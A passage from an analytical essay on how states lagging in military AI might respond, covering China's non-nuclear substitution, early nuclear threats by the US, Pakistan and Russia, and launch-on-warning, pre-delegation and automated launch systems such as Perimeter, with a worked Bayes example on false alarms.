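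War explains the fast improvement at least as well as sanctions do. Ruzic calls Ukraine the world's most rapidly adapting military AI system, yet Ukraine can buy Western technology, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, paid for its Bumblebees. Ruzic treats Ukraine as a separate case because it is fighting for survival. But Russia is fighting the same war, so his comparison cannot separate the effect of sanctions from that of combat. The American Replicator programme, which buys drones in large numbers, aims to turn an idea into a working weapon in 18 to 24 months, and the United States is not under sanctions.

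The Lancet figures also provide little evidence about AI, because they do not separate strikes guided by software from those guided by an operator. The useful lesson for a lagging state is that cheap weapons, improved quickly, can destroy expensive ones, but being poor or cut off from good chips is not in itself an advantage.

### China's substitute for nuclear threats

China relied on non-nuclear weapons to offset American power long before the AI race. In *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025), Fiona Cunningham calls China's approach "strategic substitution". China would threaten to escalate a war using cyberattacks, counterspace weapons (which disable satellites) and precise conventional missiles, while keeping its nuclear weapons for retaliation. Its opponent would then have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. China was responding to American conventional superiority rather than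 to AI, so the case is an analogy, but the same weapons could now attack the sensors, links and computers of an AI-equipped force.

China could have threatened to use nuclear weapons first, as Russia and Pakistan have done, but its leaders doubted that another nuclear power would believe them. Building an army that could defeat the United States outright would have taken decades. Missiles, cyberattacks and counterspace weapons were likely to give China believable threats much sooner.

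Cunningham argues that crises prompted each of China's searches for new weapons. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, China learned that it might have to fight the United States over Taiwan, and in December 1995 it decided to build up its conventional missiles. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the United States said was a mistake. China's leader, Jiang Zemin, told the armed forces to urgently find more leverage, and their chief of general staff said they had to learn to "win from a position of inferiority". China then turned to offensive cyber operations and counterspace weapons, and tested an anti-satellite missile in 2007.

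Cunningham drew on hundreds of Chinese-language sources, including biographies and official chronologies, and interviewed more than 50 Chinese experts. In a talk on the book, she explained that she began each case history before the crisis to check whether China had simply bought new weapons as soon as they became available. China had much of the necessary technology earlier but had not used it in this way. She also compared each weapon with a similar one that China pursued for ordinary fighting.

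This is strong evidence that the crises mattered, though chance and rivalry within the armed forces did too. China had short-range missiles to fire in 1995 partly because American pressure had stopped it from exporting them to the Middle East. The missile force, which until then had only nuclear weapons, wanted a role in wars it expected to stay non-nuclear.

Some of these weapons have lost value. After about 2010, China's dependence on computers made its leaders worry about retaliation in kind, and they tightened control over cyber operations. The disappointing results of Russian cyberattacks in Ukraine gave Chinese analysts another reason to doubt the value of cyberattacks. The United States is also replacing a few expensive satellites with large constellations similar to Starlink, the commercial internet network. Destroying five satellites, enough to cripple a system of ten, would hardly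 affect a system of a thousand.

China's nuclear buildup since 2019 raises the question of whether it has given up on substituting non-nuclear weapons for nuclear threats. In *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, Cunningham says she has found little evidence that China now favours nuclear first use or has more faith in nuclear threats. She attributes the faster buildup mainly to changes in who influences nuclear strategy. A larger retaliatory force is consistent with her account and could even support substitution, because daring an opponent to use nuclear weapons first is safer for a state that can survive the attack. But the buildup shows that non-nuclear weapons did not satisfy China's need for security.

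It also gives China choices it lacked in 2000. If Chinese leaders came to believe that nuclear threats could work, they could combine them with cyber and space attacks, which would then no longer substitute for them. Cunningham thinks AI could also lead China away from substitution if it gave China a large enough advantage to win a conventional war outright. Nobody has tested substitution in a serious crisis, so its survival so far is little evidence of whether it would work.

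### Chinese writing about an AI-enabled enemy

Chinese military authors now write about confusing and slowing an opponent that relies on AI. The clearest example is "dissipative warfare", which Wang Ronghui described in the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, in May 2023 and again in September 2025. The name comes from physics, where entropy measures disorder. As Ruzic summarises it, an army would increase the disorder in an enemy's military, political and economic systems by repeatedly sensing, deciding, acting and checking the result.

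In Ruzic's interpretation, Wang wants Chinese forces to exploit the time Western armies spend on human review and legal checks by creating problems faster than American procedures can resolve them. This is plausible, but one author's articles in a military newspaper are weak evidence of how China would fight. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes a more concrete approach, in which China would disrupt American decision networks with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and long-range strikes. These closely resemble the weapons Cunningham describes.

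The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) wants the United States to respond with smaller, faster staffs that use AI to cut decision time from days to minutes. This would give an enemy less time to exploit, but it could also make deception easier because staff would have less time to notice false data.

China would face the same problem. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) identify integration as the key to the army's goal of "intelligentization", its term for building AI into warfare. As China connects its forces more closely, it stands to lose more from attacks on those connections.

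### When blinding looks like a first strike

Some of these countermeasures, such as covering launchers or setting out decoys, are fairly safe because they do nothing to the rival's forces. Attacking satellites, radars or command networks is far more dangerous, because some of these systems may also warn of a nuclear attack or carry nuclear orders. A state about to launch a nuclear first strike would have good reason to disable the same systems.

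A lagging state that fears for its mobile launchers has the most reason to blind its rival's sensors early in a crisis, just as the launchers leave their garrisons. The rival would see missiles moving out while its own satellites failed, and might have only minutes to decide whether this was a defensive measure or the start of an attack. The satellites could also have failed because of an ordinary fault, and the Atlantic Council warns that operators will find it harder to distinguish such faults from foreign interference as AI systems become more complex.

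Participants in an Atlantic Council workshop considered how NATO should respond to an imagined swarm of AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to physical strikes and cyber operations, and thought a nuclear explosion meant to disable electronics would be highly escalatory. These preferences offer limited reassurance about escalation, because participants were choosing NATO's own response to a battlefield attack. They might judge jamming very differently if it affected the satellites that detect nuclear missile launches.

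China intended some of this danger, since part of the leverage Cunningham describes comes from the chance that a cyber or space attack will lead to nuclear war. China later planned to use these weapons in a more controlled way, but Cunningham thinks their growing overlap with nuclear forces makes that harder.

Little research exists on how such attacks would affect a nuclear crisis, according to RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026). Horowitz (2026) links a state's use of AI to its confidence in its second strike. If so, a leading state that doubted it could retaliate because its sensors had been blinded might automate more of its warning and response. People would then have less time to discover that the attack on the sensors was only meant to hide a few launchers.

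## Threatening to use nuclear weapons earlier

A lagging state that expects to lose a conventional war can try to prevent the war by threatening to use nuclear weapons early. It may not need new weapons, and its leader can make the threat in a single speech. If the rival believes the threat, winning the conventional war no longer looks worth the risk. But if the rival attacks anyway, the lagging state must either start a nuclear war that could destroy it or reveal that it was bluffing.

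### Narang's three postures

In his 2014 book *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era*, the political scientist Vipin Narang studied how smaller nuclear powers make such choices. He compared their nuclear postures and found three types. A posture is broader than official doctrine, because it covers when and how a state would really use its weapons, judged by its forces, technology and security priorities as well as its statements (Cho and Petrovics 2022).

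| Posture | Purpose | Weapons | Command | Public signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic | Get a powerful ally to intervene | A handful, perhaps unassembled | A small, secretive group | Hints, aimed mainly at the ally |
| Assured retaliation | Deter nuclear attack and coercion | Enough to survive a first strike | Political leaders keep tight control | Open about having weapons, vague about where they are |
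| Asymmetric escalation | Deter conventional attack by threatening to use nuclear weapons first | Some that can quickly hit an invading army, others held in reserve | Armed forces hold the weapons and may have some authority to fire them | Open about the weapons and the willingness to use them early |

IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017) lists Israel and South Africa as examples of the catalytic posture, India and China of assured retaliation, and France and Pakistan of asymmetric escalation. Krepon (2015) argues, however, that every nuclear force sends mixed messages that fit all three categories.

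*Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (McAllister, Coe and colleagues, 2015) discusses Narang's theory of how states choose a nuclear posture. A state with a reliable patron picks the catalytic posture. A state with no patron and a stronger conventional enemy nearby picks asymmetric escalation, which means threatening to use nuclear weapons first. For other states, the choice depends on money and on how far politicians trust their officers. Two reviewers, Andrew Coe and Alexandre Debs, think security conditions alone explain almost every case. If they are right, a state whose rival gained a conventional advantage from AI could be pushed towards threatening first use, whatever its domestic politics.

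Narang also concluded that only asymmetric escalation reliably deters conventional attacks. Coe considers the statistics behind this conclusion the weakest part of the book. A dangerous neighbour affects both a state's choice of posture and how often it is attacked, but Narang left this out of his calculations. Coe finds the histories of individual crises, especially those between India and Pakistan, more convincing.

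### The New Look

In 1953 the Soviet Union had far more troops in Europe than the United States and its allies. President Eisenhower thought that matching them would damage the American economy, so he chose to rely on nuclear weapons, in which the United States was well ahead. Under his New Look policy, approved that October, the armed forces were to treat nuclear weapons as no less available in war than any other munition.

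The United States was deliberately vague in public about when it would use nuclear weapons. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said in January 1954 that it would respond to aggression by means and at places of its own choosing. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites records of National Security Council meetings in which officials were more specific, planning to destroy the Soviet nuclear bomber force first once a major war seemed imminent. This would have been a pre-emptive attack, made because a state believes its enemy is about to strike. A state that plans to use nuclear weapons first has good reason to destroy the weapons its enemy would retaliate with, so a policy meant to offset Soviet armies also threatened Soviet nuclear forces.

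The American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The Soviet Union did not invade Western Europe, though nobody can show that it would have otherwise. It built bombers and missiles that could reach American cities, which made it harder to believe that Washington would start a nuclear war over a small attack in Germany. From 1961 the Kennedy administration tried to strengthen conventional forces so that the allies could fight for longer before facing that decision. NATO adopted a similar strategy in 1967 but kept the option of using nuclear weapons first.

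The New Look did not involve AI, so the case is an analogy. It suggests that nuclear threats can quickly make up for a gap in conventional forces, but become less believable as the rival's own nuclear forces improve.

### Pakistan's answer to India

Pakistan has a smaller army and a much smaller economy than India. According to Narang's *Posturing for Peace?* (2010), Pakistan moved from a catalytic posture to asymmetric escalation in 1998, the year both countries tested nuclear weapons. *Pakistan's Nuclear Posture*, his Belfer Center policy brief based on this research, explains that Pakistan threatened to use nuclear weapons against Indian ground forces, probably on Pakistani soil. India had to fear both a launch ordered by Pakistan's leaders and an unauthorized launch by a local commander.

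India considered large conventional attacks on Pakistan during the Kargil war of 1999, in a crisis in 2002, and after gunmen from a Pakistan-based group killed at least 163 people in Mumbai in 2008. It held back each time, partly because it feared nuclear escalation. General Shankar Roychowdhury, a former Indian army chief, said publicly that Pakistan's nuclear threat had deterred India after the Mumbai attack.

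Indian officers looked for a way to attack Pakistan without provoking a nuclear response. Under a plan called Cold Start, India would keep armoured units close to the border and seize limited objectives before Pakistan was ready or foreign governments could intervene. India was unlikely to believe that Pakistan would destroy Delhi over a few kilometres of desert, so Pakistan built a smaller weapon to make a nuclear response to a limited invasion more believable. It first tested this weapon, a nuclear-capable missile called Nasr with a range of about 60 kilometres, in April 2011.

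Pakistan has never published an exact threshold for using nuclear weapons. Italian researchers reported in 2002 that Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of its nuclear planning, had listed four conditions: India conquers a large part of Pakistan, destroys a large part of its army or air force, strangles its economy, or destabilises it politically. The short-range Nasr missile suggests that a much smaller loss of territory might be enough.

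Nasr has a range of 60 kilometres, so it has to be near the front to be useful, where an advancing army could overrun it. In a brief that predates Nasr, Narang warned that Cold Start might push Pakistan to keep its weapons permanently ready to fire. He also thought that any locks on the weapons were probably weak, because commanders would need to fire the weapons if they lost contact with their leaders. Terrorists who wanted to steal a weapon would have a reason to provoke a crisis with India, since Pakistan would then move its weapons out of storage.

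India has not launched a Cold Start-style ground offensive, but it has retaliated in other ways. Its aircraft bombed a site near Balakot, inside Pakistan, in February 2019. In May 2025 it attacked targets across Pakistan, including air bases, with missiles, aircraft and drones during four days of fighting. The brief's claim that Pakistan's posture had neutralised India's conventional options is out of date. Nuclear threats may still have helped deter a ground offensive, though the expense of a ground war and doubts about India's readiness for one could also explain India's restraint.

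The case is again an analogy, but it is relevant to a state facing an AI-equipped rival. Such a rival might well prefer precise long-range attacks to an invasion, and short-range nuclear missiles are of little use against an enemy that does not invade.

### Russia's 2024 doctrine

Russia has relied more on nuclear weapons since the Cold War because its conventional forces are weaker than NATO's. It already fears falling behind the United States and China in AI-enabled warfare, according to research cited in *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2025).

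The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists uncrewed combat vehicles among the military risks that nuclear deterrence should counter, alongside missile defences, hypersonic weapons and precise non-nuclear weapons, but it does not mention AI. AI was therefore at most a minor cause of the new policy compared with the war in Ukraine.

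The main changes from the previous version, issued in 2020, concern when Russia might use nuclear weapons.

| Event | 2020 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | Must threaten the existence of the Russian state | Must critically threaten the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |
| Attack with weapons of mass destruction | Against Russia or its allies | Also against Russian forces or facilities abroad |
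| Reliable data on a launch | Ballistic missiles attacking Russia or its allies | Also a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or other aerial weapons that cross Russia's border |
| Attack on key state or military sites | Must threaten to disrupt Russia's nuclear response | Unchanged |

*Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, interprets these changes as lowering the declared threshold for nuclear use. A Belfer Center comparison of the two texts notes that the condition about a massive launch is entirely new. It is also unusual because aircraft and drones often carry only conventional weapons, so Russia is reserving the right to respond with nuclear weapons to an attack that may be non-nuclear. Another clause treats an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state supports it, which fits Ukraine and its Western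 suppliers.

The document leaves open when Russia would use nuclear weapons. It doesn't specify how many weapons make a launch "massive", and its conditions allow but do not require the president to respond with nuclear weapons. One of its principles is that an adversary should be uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use. Zatsepina explains that the Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" and covers active steps to hold an opponent back. A vague threshold suits this purpose because it may discourage actions that Russia would never answer with nuclear weapons.

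TRT World's *What is new about Russia's 'new nuclear doctrine'?* (2024) notes that Putin signed the doctrine just as the United States allowed Ukraine to fire Western weapons deep into Russia. But he had announced the main changes eight weeks earlier, on 25 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*, so the American decision did not prompt the new wording. Western governments were already debating that decision in September, though, and he may have hoped to influence it.

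Ukraine fired American missiles into Russia on 19 November 2024, the day Putin signed the revised nuclear doctrine. Two days later Russia hit the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new intermediate-range missile, Oreshnik, without a nuclear warhead. In March 2025 Russia said it had shot down 337 Ukrainian drones in one night, which would seem to meet the doctrine's condition of a massive launch across its border. That June, Ukrainian drones attacked Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. Operators launched the drones from lorries inside Russia, so the drones did not cross the border, but they did hit part of its nuclear force. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in any of these cases.

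The threats may still be serious. Putin might react differently to a NATO air campaign that threatened his rule, and fear of escalation had earlier made Washington slow to give Ukraine long-range missiles. But the broader Russia makes its conditions for nuclear use, the more often other states can meet one and see that Russia does not respond with nuclear weapons.

### How AI could lead to the same threat

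Horowitz and colleagues argue that AI could recreate the gap in conventional military power behind these cases. Autonomous weapons can react faster than people, and swarms of them may coordinate better than forces under direct human control. If this gave one side a decisive advantage, a nuclear-armed opponent might threaten to use nuclear weapons, or even use them, to avoid defeat. Russian strategists have considered the idea, and two of them wrote in 2009 that robotic systems might one day "yield results comparable to the battlefield efficiency of nuclear weapons".

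The speed of an invasion matters as well as its final result. A state whose capital is 100 kilometres from the border might want five days to issue a nuclear threat and negotiate before the capital falls. If the enemy advances 5 kilometres a day, the state's leaders can wait until it is 75 kilometres inside the country. If AI helps the enemy advance 20 kilometres a day, they have to make the threat as soon as the invasion begins. Their nuclear threshold has moved from 25 kilometres outside the capital to the border, even though they are no more aggressive than before.

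AI could instead make a weaker state rely less on nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues point out that most AI and robotics come from commercial companies and spread more easily than stealth technology or fighter engines. A weaker state that could buy or copy them might defend itself better with conventional weapons. The cheap drones that Ukraine has used against a larger army support this possibility.

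Horowitz gives a further reason for doubt in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Governments usually plan to use nuclear weapons when a conventional war is going badly and time is short, so an AI-assisted defeat would not take them completely by surprise. He argues that even a rapid conventional defeat need not undermine nuclear deterrence, because the loser could still retaliate against a nuclear attack.

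That is reassuring about nuclear attacks, but less so about early nuclear threats. A state can keep its second-strike capability and still lose its army in a week, and asymmetric escalation is most tempting in that situation. Existing plans also assume that defeat would take a certain amount of time. If AI made defeat much faster, planners would have to advise using nuclear weapons earlier, as in the example of the capital. Horowitz himself expects Russia to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war than the United States would, because Russia sees itself as conventionally inferior.

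He also makes an exception for states whose conventional and nuclear forces share command systems. An attacker that used AI to find and destroy headquarters quickly might unintentionally cut a leader's control over nuclear weapons. The leader could then feel pressure to use them while they still could.

### Would a leader carry out the threat?

A threat to use nuclear weapons against a stronger nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out looks suicidal. An article published by the Carnegie Endowment explains how it might still make sense for North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. He could use some weapons to stop an invading army and keep longer-range ones aimed at American cities. Washington would then have to decide whether removing him was worth losing a city. Kim would also remember that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, who had no nuclear weapons, were overthrown and later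 killed.

A leader's willingness depends on what defeat would cost. Suppose that a limited nuclear strike either makes the enemy stop, at no further cost to the leader, or brings full nuclear retaliation. If *p* is the chance that the enemy stops, the strike is worth the risk to a coldly calculating leader when:

(1 − *p*) × cost of retaliation < cost of losing the war

If a leader rates the harm from retaliation at 100 and the harm from losing a distant province at 10, carrying out a nuclear threat makes sense only when the leader is more than 90 percent sure that the enemy will stop rather than retaliate. If defeat would end the regime and probably kill the leader, a harm of 90, a chance just above 10 percent that the enemy will stop is enough. Early nuclear threats are therefore most believable when a state is defending its survival rather than something it could live without.

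Whether a nuclear threat works also depends on how much the enemy has at stake. Zatsepina cites the analysts Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, who argue that Russian strategists expect the United States to hold back in a regional war because its interests there are limited and far from home. A threat can also work if leaders might lose control of events. Even if India doubts that Pakistan's government would order a nuclear strike, it can be deterred by the belief that a frightened officer might fire without orders. But this risk also endangers Pakistan, because such an officer could start a nuclear war that its government doesn't want.

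AI could also weaken the threat by making the threatening state's nuclear reserve easier to find. Asymmetric escalation requires a reserve that can survive the enemy's response, and a rival that used AI to locate submarines and mobile launchers might hope to destroy it. The rival would then have less reason to stop fighting after a limited nuclear strike, and more reason to attack the reserve as soon as it heard the threat. A state that lags in both conventional warfare and hiding its weapons therefore has the most reason to threaten nuclear use early, even though it can least expect the threat to work.

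A rival that treats the threat as a bluff usually starts with small steps, as India did with its air strikes. The threatening state can ignore them, but each one it ignores makes the next more likely. To make the threat believable again, it may move weapons forward or loosen control over them, which makes an accident more likely. Verbal threats are safer, and Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, observes in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that India and Pakistan often rely on loud rhetoric instead of raising alert levels. But a rival that has heard many empty warnings may miss a serious one.

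The rival's counter-threat can be just as hard to believe. India promises massive retaliation for any nuclear attack, even one small weapon used against its tanks inside Pakistan. A paper from the Indian group DRAS, which takes a strongly Indian view, acknowledges that this promise creates a dilemma. To keep the promise, India would have to destroy Pakistani cities and expect to lose some of its own. If each government thinks the other is bluffing, both may escalate further than they otherwise would.

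Debs adds that a conventionally stronger state should not also threaten to use nuclear weapons first, because its weaker rival might then decide to use its own even sooner.

### China's no-first-use pledge

China shows that a weaker state does not have to threaten early nuclear use. Since its first nuclear test in October 1964, it has promised not to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, even though it faced a much stronger Soviet Union, United States or both for most of that period. To make up for the gap, it turned in the 1990s to the non-nuclear weapons that Cunningham describes.

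Narang's theory predicts that a state without a patron will choose asymmetric escalation if it faces a stronger enemy nearby. China did not choose it, but Narang reconciles this with the theory by classing China as conventionally strong, because its population and territory would let it retreat and wear an invader down. Debs would class China as weak, in which case the theory's prediction is wrong.

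Narang's explanation is reasonable for a Soviet invasion of the mainland, but China's large territory would help much less in a war over Taiwan. If China's restraint depended on being able to retreat inland to gain time, a fast defeat at sea by AI-equipped American forces might test that restraint in a way that past threats did not. If the restraint came from doubts that anyone would believe a Chinese nuclear threat, as Cunningham argues, better American AI would not necessarily change it.

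The CGSR review found that China still appears to follow the pledge, but outsiders disagree about whether China would keep it if it were losing a war. The US Department of Defense said in its 2024 report that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's survival. A 2004 textbook for China's missile force also discussed lowering the nuclear threshold if an enemy with better conventional weapons threatened targets such as nuclear power stations or large dams. Scholars dispute whether the passage meant using nuclear weapons or only threatening to use them.

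The hardest case for China's no-first-use pledge is a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. Suppose the United States used AI to find Chinese mobile launchers and destroyed them with conventional missiles. China would break its pledge if it responded with nuclear weapons, but it might lose its deterrent if it didn't. Chinese leaders could announce an exception for such attacks, but the pledge would then reassure other countries less, and American officials who already doubt it would feel their doubts were confirmed.

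China could easily break its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first in an emergency, so foreign planners look for physical signs that it means to keep it. One sign is that China stores most of its warheads away from their missiles, which makes a sudden first strike difficult. China's move towards faster launch weakens that evidence, although a state that only wanted to retaliate against a faster enemy might also make this change.

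## Launching faster and delegating the decision

A lagging state may fear that a rival with better AI could destroy its missiles, kill its leader or cut its communications before anyone orders retaliation. Chinese researchers express the same worry in a scenario in which Americans decide on nuclear use in 90 seconds. The state can respond by changing how quickly its weapons fire and who may fire them. Some of these changes need only an order, which makes them cheaper and faster than building new weapons.

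Four such changes are easy to confuse, although each protects against a different loss and makes a different mistake more likely.

| Change | What the state does | Loss it guards against | Mistake it makes likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher alert | Mounts warheads, keeps crews on duty, sends submarines to sea | Missiles caught in storage or in garrison | An accident or theft, or a rival that mistakes the preparations for an attack |
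| Launch on warning | Fires when sensors report an attack | Missiles destroyed in their silos | Firing because of a false alarm |
| Pre-delegation | Gives commanders authority to fire in advance | The leader, or contact with the leader | A commander fires without good reason or on partial information |
| Automation | Lets a machine make the launch decision | Everyone who could give the order in time | A fault, a hack or an unfamiliar event causes a launch that nobody stops |

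Raising the alert level is the mildest change because a state can still wait after making its missiles ready to fire. A state that launches on warning fires without waiting to see whether anything explodes, and it cannot recall a ballistic missile after launch.

Pre-delegation protects against a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill a country's leaders. It need not mean launching quickly. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens only after concluding that the British government no longer exists. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority in various circumstances, as Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Out of the Loop* (2025). The danger is that a commander who loses radio contact cannot easily tell whether the capital has been destroyed or a transmitter has failed.

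Nuclear forces have automated many routine steps since the 1960s. In the American system for sending launch orders, a person had to activate the process, and machines then delivered the order to commanders in the field. Automating the decision to launch is far more dangerous than automating the delivery of the order.

AI could make launch on warning and pre-delegation more tempting even if it is never used in nuclear weapons systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that leaders who fear a rapid, AI-assisted conventional defeat may adopt both as precautions. Hypersonic missiles could create similar pressure, but with AI, leaders could also delegate the launch decision to a machine.

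### What an alarm is worth

Launch on warning is only as safe as the warning. Imagine a system that detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × *p*) / (0.99 × *p* + 0.0001 × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the prior, the probability assigned to an attack that day before any alarm sounds. Suppose it is one in a million. Over 100 million such days there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms, so about 1 percent of its alarms would be real.

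If a crisis raised the prior to one in 1,000, 100,000 such days would again include 100 attacks and 99 real alarms, but only about ten false ones. The same alarm would then be real about 91 percent of the time.

The sensors are equally good in both cases, so the difference comes from the prior. In a real crisis, the prior is a guess about the enemy's intentions. A few variations show how much the result depends on that guess.

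| Situation | Prior chance of attack that day | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 1% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 91% |
| Crisis that is less dangerous than it looks | 1 in 100,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 9% |
| Crisis in which false alarms are more common | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 | 50% |

In the third case, leaders who wrongly put the prior probability of an attack at one in 1,000 would be 91 percent sure that they were under attack when they should be 9 percent sure. The fourth case is realistic too, because a rival may be jamming sensors or moving missiles and aircraft in ways that confuse the sensors.

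A second sensor helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose a satellite reports an attack in the crisis, but an equally good radar that should also detect the missiles reports nothing. The chance of an attack then drops from 91 percent to about 9 percent. But the radar may not detect the missiles until well after the satellite does, and a state that intends to fire quickly may not wait that long.

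Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had to judge such an alarm on 26 September 1983, when the Oko satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected from clouds rather than rocket engines.

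Petrov could not have launched anything himself, but if he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to believe him. They already suspected the United States of planning a first strike, and Soviet intelligence had a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk. Schwartz and Horowitz say that the Soviets gave it selective data that mostly confirmed what they already believed, and that the resulting bias contributed to a scare that November, when the Soviets put nuclear forces on higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

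Neither Oko nor VRYAN used machine learning, but a modern model could repeat VRYAN's mistake if intelligence officers gave it slanted reports about a rival's intentions. The model would then inflate the prior probability of an attack, and leaders would take the next false alarm more seriously than they should.

### China's early-warning counterstrike

The US Department of Defense calls China's version of launch on warning an "early warning counterstrike". A Chinese military textbook discussed the idea in 2013, long before the current AI boom, so it did not begin as a response to AI. The vulnerability of China's new silos is a more obvious reason than AI for China to pursue it now.

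According to the Pentagon's 2025 report, China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of its launch and get a warning to a command centre within three to four minutes. If a missile from the United States took 30 minutes to arrive, China would have about 26 minutes left to check the warning, decide and launch. A submarine-launched missile with a ten-minute flight would leave about six minutes, and Chinese crews would need part of that time to launch their own missiles.

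Launch on warning also requires a higher alert level, because crews cannot fetch a warhead from a distant storage site and mount it in six minutes. As long as China stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles, it can launch on warning only the missiles that already have warheads mounted.

China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but if it fired in response to a false alarm, it would start a nuclear war while believing it was keeping that promise. Experience reduces such errors but does not remove them. The United States had serious false alarms in 1979 and 1980, after about two decades of running warning systems, and China's warning satellites are much newer.

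### Retaliating without the leader

The Soviet Union responded to the threat of decapitation with a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once somebody had switched it on, it was supposed to monitor radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it would check whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it would pass launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead.

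Accounts disagree on how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most versions that Horowitz cites, the system first contacted the General Staff. If nobody replied, it transferred launch authority to local commanders and fired communication rockets that broadcast the order to attack. The accounts leave different amounts of discretion to the people at the end of the process, because an official given authority can still decide not to use it, while a commander given an order may assume that somebody else has already decided.

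On either account, Perimeter combined automation with pre-delegation. A machine would judge whether the leaders were dead, but a person would still have to act. The system may even have made a launch on a false alarm less likely. Without it, a Soviet leader might feel pressed to fire before the warheads arrived, but a leader who trusted it could wait out a doubtful alarm because retaliation would still be possible.

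In *War on the Rocks* in 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needed its own AI-based version of the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, because hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones left too little time for people to respond. Their proposal shows that fear for the chain of command also arises in stronger states.

North Korea's law of September 2022 on nuclear forces deals with the same danger. The law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan made in advance, if an attack by hostile forces endangers the country's nuclear command system. South Korea had openly planned since 2016 to attack the North's leadership in a war, which is enough to explain the clause without AI.

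"Automatically" could mean that a computer would fire the missiles. But the same law puts nuclear weapons under Kim Jong Un's sole command, so the clause may instead describe pre-delegation, in which his officers have standing orders to launch if he is killed or out of contact. Either way, a conventional missile that hit the wrong headquarters could set off a nuclear attack. A failed communications line might do the same if officers mistook it for the start of a decapitation strike.

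### Who is likely to take the risk

Horowitz theorizes that states less confident in their second strike will accept more dangerous automation. Automation can make a force faster and keep it operating longer, but it may be less reliable. A state that already expects to be able to retaliate has little reason to take that risk, but one that expects to lose its weapons or its leader may think an unreliable machine is better than none.

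Horowitz points to American caution as support. In 2016, while the United States was developing the B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles said he expected the B-21 to have a crew and liked having people in control of a nuclear mission. Russia, by contrast, has developed the uncrewed Poseidon torpedo, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than states with safer arsenals.

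Horowitz also thinks that AI is most likely to endanger stability early on, while people still overrate it, and that the danger should ease as they learn from experience what it can do. A lagging state that rushes AI into its nuclear forces to make up for a weak position would probably do so during this more dangerous early period.

The Soviet Union fits the theory poorly. When it built Perimeter in the 1980s, it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, more than enough to retaliate after almost any attack, but it feared losing the leaders who would give the order. The theory can explain this if a secure second strike includes a secure chain of command, but then the number of surviving missiles is a poor predictor of which states will automate.

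Russia's interest in uncrewed weapons is another difficulty for the theory, because Russia has a large nuclear arsenal. Horowitz attributes that interest to Russia's weaker conventional forces. This is plausible, but the theory becomes harder to disprove if either nuclear or conventional weakness can explain automation.

Horowitz adds that autocrats may distrust their own officers and welcome machines that reduce the number of people needed to carry out a launch. North Korea is both an autocracy and highly vulnerable, so the effect of its vulnerability is hard to separate from the effect of its regime type. Researchers would learn more by studying democracies that doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack and autocracies that don't doubt theirs.

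To test the theory, researchers would have to estimate how confident each state was before it decided how to use AI, perhaps from internal assessments or from how many submarines it kept at sea. They could then check whether less confident states automated more. The argument would be circular if they inferred low confidence from the automation itself.

Changes within one country would be better evidence, because its political system would stay roughly the same. The theory would gain support if China automated parts of its launch process soon after American radar satellites began tracking vehicles, or if a state acquired quieter submarines and then returned automated tasks to people. If vulnerable states kept people in charge throughout while secure states automated first, that would count strongly against it. Secrecy will make all of this hard to observe.

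### A wargame about vulnerable command systems

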